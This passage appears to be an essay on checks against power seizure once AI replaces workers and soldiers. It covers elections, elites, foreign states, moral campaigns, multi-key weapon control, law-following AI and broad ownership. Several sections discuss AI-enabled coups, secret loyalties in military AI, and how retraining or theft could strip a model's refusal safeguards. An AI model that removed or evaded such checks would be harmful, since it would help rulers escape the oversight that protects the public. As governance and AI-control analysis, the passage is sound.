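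The record is also less conclusive than it looks. Zero failures in 736 years is consistent with a yearly risk of about 0.4 percent, which would give a democracy an 18 percent chance of falling within fifty years. Thailand had reached roughly Argentina's 1975 income when its army seized power in 2014, and Turkey was richer than that when its elected government began jailing opponents and journalists in large numbers.

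In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend democratically governed market economies as the best arrangement even for the far future. They think people who warn of permanent disempowerment underestimate the institutions that have kept similar predictions of crisis from coming true in liberal societies. Marx, for example, expected capitalism to make workers poorer until they overthrew it, but voters in many countries got factory laws and pensions instead. On this view, people who lost their jobs to AI would still vote, and a majority of voters could tax and regulate the companies that had replaced them.

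A very productive economy could easily afford to support the public. But the workers Marx wrote about could strike as well as vote, so the failure of his prediction is weak evidence about voters who cannot strike. Relying on elections also assumes that whoever commands the automated force will leave office after losing one.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem that could arise even if every leader left office on time. An elected oversight board might need AI to explain what the government's other AI systems had done, and the board would then have no independent way to check the explanation.

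### Nobles who restrained the doge

A ruler who needs no voters may still need allies. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson models leaders who recruit supporters by promising to reward them after victory. A leader who wins is tempted to break that promise. He can recruit more people if his supporters form a court that could bring him down for cheating any one of them. So a leader may accept limits on his power that protect his supporters, because those limits help him win power.

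Venice limited the power of its ruler, the doge, for centuries. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), by the economists Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler, explains how long-distance trade created these limits and later helped to close the city's ruling class to newcomers. In the early eleventh century, powerful families tried to make the office of doge hereditary, but Venetians stopped them in 1032. In 1172, a crowd turned on a doge who had lost a fleet, and one man stabbed him to death. A council of leading citizens then took over the choice of his successor. Later doges had to swear an oath that listed what they could not do, and officials revised it after each doge died. A doge could not open letters from foreign governments without his councillors present.

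Many of the merchants who wanted these limits came from new families. Under a contract called the *colleganza*, an investor in Venice put up money, and a traveling merchant took goods overseas and typically kept a quarter of the profit. A poor man willing to risk the voyage could become rich this way and then demand a say in government.

The established families eventually shut the newcomers out. From 1297 they restricted membership of the Great Council, and by 1323 membership was hereditary. The nobles then used their political control to keep other people out of the most profitable trade. A little over a thousand men held all political power in a city of about 100,000.

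The nobles continued to restrain the doge. In 1355 Doge Marino Faliero plotted with some commoners to overthrow them, and they had him beheaded. Killing him preserved both the limits on his office and the nobles' monopoly on power. Ordinary Venetians benefited from courts and grain stores that the nobles maintained, but Venice also needed sailors and shipbuilders, so we cannot credit those benefits to rivalry among nobles alone.

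Strong elites can even make things worse for everybody else. A Fortune article (2026) on Venezuela and Cuba argues that dictators who face strong elites have to accommodate them, often by repressing outsiders who might challenge them. Cuba's Communist Party and army have gained independence from the country's leader, and the author expects that this could make the government more repressive if it opens the economy.

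A divided elite could still help the public if one faction wanted its support. In 1831 Britain's Whigs hoped that the people they wanted to give the vote to would support them. But a faction seeks allies who make it stronger. If votes no longer decided who governed and machines did the fighting, a faction would gain more from building another data center than from winning public support.

Rivalry among AI companies might at least prevent one person from controlling all the machines. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical remedy, along with changes to political institutions. A president planning a coup would have more trouble if three companies supplied the army than if one did. But the three companies could agree to exclude everyone else, as Venice's nobles did.

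### What competition between states rewards

Foreign governments can also stop a ruler or help one, depending on their own interests and politics. In December 2016 Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election, conceded and then changed his mind. The next month, troops from Senegal and other West African countries crossed the border, and Jammeh left within days. But in 2011 foreign troops helped Bahrain's king defeat his opponents.

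Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that competition between states favors whatever form of state is most effective with the technology of the time. ("Anarchy" here means the absence of a world government.) When factories and mass armies needed educated, willing people, governments that included them had an advantage. If AI removed that advantage, the same competition might favor governments that excluded them.

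Dafoe gave the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He replied to the familiar saying that technology only opens a door by adding that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." A group can ignore a new technology until a rival gains strength by using it. The group then has to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopted new technology faster when no small group of states dominated the world. They attribute this to governments' fear of attack or coercion. The finding shows that competition between states speeds up adoption, but not that it determines how a government treats its people.

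Suppose two automated states each produce 100 a year, and every 10 they reinvest raises their yearly output by 1. The first spends 40 percent of its output on its people, reinvests the rest and grows by 6 percent a year. The second spends 5 percent on its people and grows by 9.5 percent. After twenty years, the second economy is 1.9 times as large as the first, which could be enough to win a war.

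Now suppose that both economies are so productive that a good life for everybody costs only 2 percent of output. The generous state grows by 9.8 percent a year, and a state that spends nothing on its people grows by 10 percent. After twenty years, the second state's economy is about 4 percent larger. Competition would therefore be most dangerous early on, when supporting people who no longer worked was still expensive. The example leaves out elections, which might slow military decisions but might also remove a leader who kept making bad ones.

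Weaker states do not always disappear. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, agrees that territorial states had competitive advantages, but stresses that states had to recognize one another and preferred partners that could keep agreements. Governments could in principle refuse to trade with a state that excluded its people, or refuse to sell it chips. They would be more likely to do this if their own voters demanded it.

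Ending the competition might not be enough. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* suggests that leaders try to maximize their resources whether or not foreign rivals threaten them, because they also have rivals at home. A treaty limiting military AI could slow the replacement of soldiers without giving a ruler any new reason to listen to people he did not need.

Competition between countries can also reward a government for treating people well. In 1952 the United States Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end school segregation, partly because discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills." Black Americans benefited because Washington wanted support abroad. This motive would weaken if foreign opinion no longer affected the outcome of wars or export sales. Escaping a bad government might also become harder, because countries have admitted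 migrants partly to meet a need for workers that an automated country would not have.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Some people protect others without needing anything from them. Britain banned its ships from the Atlantic slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' ships. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year. Most of that cost came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, which are hard to measure, so the 2 percent figure is uncertain. But Britain had dominated the slave trade and grew sugar with slave labor, so giving up both was clearly not the most profitable choice.

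Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign to British religious politics. Many of its supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) or evangelicals within it. They saw slavery as a national sin for which God would punish Britain, and as part of the corruption of its ruling class. In 1792 almost 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Parliament was often closely divided, and governments needed the votes of members who cared about abolition more than almost anything else.

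Britain used its navy to suppress the slave trade abroad. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil's parliament soon passed a law that effectively ended the trade there.

Africans on a slave ship could not vote in Britain, strike against its government or refuse it taxes, so they depended on people who could. Enslaved people in the Caribbean had somewhat more leverage. In December 1831 tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica, which helped to convince Parliament that slavery could not last. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved, who had to keep working for them as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Moral conviction won enslaved people their freedom, but only the owners had enough allies in Parliament to secure compensation.

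The campaign shows that a country can bear a large cost for people it does not need. The cost was two percent of income, the same share that the generous state spent in the second example above. But the abolitionists had leverage through elections. If AI took that leverage away from the public, such people's protection would depend only on the convictions of those who controlled the machines. Even if those in control were kind, their children might not be, and the public would have no way to replace them.

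### Several keys to an automated army

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that governments guard against AI-enabled coups by dividing control of military AI among several people, buying it from more than one developer and letting independent experts test it for secret loyalties.

American nuclear missile crews work under a two-person rule, so one officer cannot launch a missile alone. The rule does not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A similar rule would restrain a ruler only if it required approval from some people he could not dismiss, such as judges and opposition legislators. Engineers could build this requirement into the weapons, which would stay inactive until enough approvers had sent a digital signature.

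The number of keys involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five keyholders. A would-be dictator has a 30 percent chance of winning over each, and in a real emergency each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing.

| Keys needed | Chance that the dictator gets enough | Chance of approval in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

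These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the ruler appointed all five, winning over one might mean winning over the rest, and the dictator's chance would be close to 30 percent in every row. Keyholders would also need time to think. They could not hold a vote during a missile attack, so they would have to approve defensive systems in advance and vote separately on other uses, especially deployment inside the country.

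Someone must also be able to prove who approved each action. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public registry for AI agents that do business. Each agent would carry a digital certificate showing whom it acts for, how much it may spend and when its authority ends, and a bank could check it in a fraction of a second. A similar registry for weapons could record which keyholders had released them. But whoever ran the business registry could also cancel certificates, so a ruler who controlled it might shut down every AI system his opponents relied on.

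A legislature could repeal the requirement for several keys, and a ruler could get around it by secretly building weapons without locks. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories as well as software. The key requirement and the inspections have to be in place before a government automates most of its force, because a ruler whose machines already obeyed him alone would have no reason to hand out keys, and nobody could force him to.

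### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Keyholders approve a mission, but they cannot supervise everything the machines do during it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would commit crimes for their owners with no fear of prison. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without having to treat them as persons with rights.

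Arbel and colleagues propose using incentives to make AI agents obey the law. The agents would run "algorithmic corporations" that had identifiable human owners, could hold property and could be sued. Because an AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, it would obey the law to avoid losing them, even if it did not care about the law itself. This might work for a company's purchasing software, but it would not work for an army, because a ruler who ordered a crime would not fine his own machines for committing it. Like human soldiers, the machines would have to refuse the order themselves, and whether they did would depend on their training.

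Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models to refuse in this way. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 says that seizing power illegitimately has always required many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands." Claude should refuse to help with such a power grab, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society is among the few things it must never do. But the constitution also tells Claude not to deceive its overseers or sabotage their work, which limits its resistance to open refusal, like Lieutenant General Kwak's in Seoul.

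Copies of the same model tend to obey or refuse an order together, whereas soldiers can decide individually. If each of 1,000 soldiers had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an order, about 100 would refuse. If 1,000 drones ran the same model, and that model had a 10 percent chance of refusing, there would be a 90 percent chance that every drone obeyed. Using models from several developers would make the drones' decisions more independent, although developers who train on similar text and copy one another's methods may produce models with the same blind spots.

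A ruler may also be able to make his orders lawful. In 1933 Germany's parliament passed a law that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and a machine that followed every statute would have followed the cabinet's laws too. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people fleeing over the Berlin Wall, but German courts convicted some of the guards after reunification. Anthropic's constitution tries to address this problem by having the model consider legitimacy as well as legality, for example whether someone is gaining power through fair elections or fraud, and whether courts and a free press can still hold him to account. That gives the model a way to recognize a dictator who has rewritten the law, though the standard it uses was written by a private company.

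Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialized ones that follow different rules. A government could also train its own model or choose another supplier, as the Pentagon told Anthropic it would. A general planning a war would see a model's refusal as a defect, even though the same refusal would protect people from a coup.

The developer could remove this safeguard by retraining the model, and so could anyone who stole a copy. Like the keys, it has to be in place before the machines replace soldiers, and it has to work much more reliably than current training does.

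### Owning a share of AI

People who could not sell their work might still own some of the machines that replaced them. In the short run, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive. In the long run, they want AI that serves individual users, so that everybody controls some part of the AI economy. They also want to bring institutions closer to ordinary people and to protect society against AI disasters without handing control to a central authority.

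Ownership can mean a right to income or a right to decide who uses the machines, and only the second gives people something to withhold. Suppose every adult received an equal share of a country's computing power and could choose who used it. If 60 percent of them withdrew their shares from the government, it would lose access to 60 percent of the country's computing power. People without jobs could then do something similar to a general strike. An annual check from an AI fund would give them money but no way to withhold computing power from the government.

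Broad ownership does not always last. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast, and many people sold their vouchers for a little cash or lost them in dishonest investment funds. Factory managers and financiers, including Khodorkovsky, bought up the shares. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people who urgently needed money from raising it that way.

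Alaska's voters created a fund for the state's oil revenue in 1976, and it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the state was short of money, and the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017 because the constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. Alaskans could still vote out the governor, and he ended his reelection campaign in 2018 when he was well behind in the polls.

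AI companies could also promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy, as *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) proposes. Such a promise is easiest to obtain early, while a windfall seems unlikely and the promise costs a company little. Someone would still have to enforce it against what would by then be one of the most powerful organizations in the world.

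A legislature or a dictator could take away the public's shares, and their owners might sell them. An elected government could still create broad ownership after most people had lost their jobs, just as Norway set up its oil fund long after it became a democracy. The public could not demand broad ownership from a ruler who no longer faced elections.

### The checks compared

The last column of the table shows whether a check has to be in place before the public loses its leverage.

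| Check | Who enforces it | What they can withhold | Whom it protects | Who could remove it | Needed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and courts | Election officials, judges, legislators and whoever commands the force | Certified results, legal approval, obedience | Citizens, most of all those in the majority | A winner who controls the automated force | Yes |
| Rival elites | Generals, company owners, party leaders | Money, equipment, political support | Mainly themselves | A ruler who buys them off or replaces them | No, but rivals need power of their own |
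| Other states | Foreign governments | Trade, chips, recognition, peace | Whomever it suits them to protect | Those governments, by changing policy | No |
| Moral conviction | Anyone with power who shares it | Votes, money, cooperation | Anyone they care about, including outsiders | Propaganda, or a generation that believes something else | No, but believers need power of their own |
| Several keys to automated force | Keyholders the ruler cannot dismiss | Permission to use the weapons | Everyone the weapons could attack, if the keyholders care about them | A legislature, or a ruler who builds weapons without locks | Yes |
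| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The model, as its developer trained it | Its own work | Everyone the law or the training covers | The developer, a thief or a government with another model | Yes |
| Broad ownership of AI | Shareholders and the courts | Computing power, if they control its use | Shareholders | A legislature, a dictator or owners who sell | Yes, unless elections still decide who governs |
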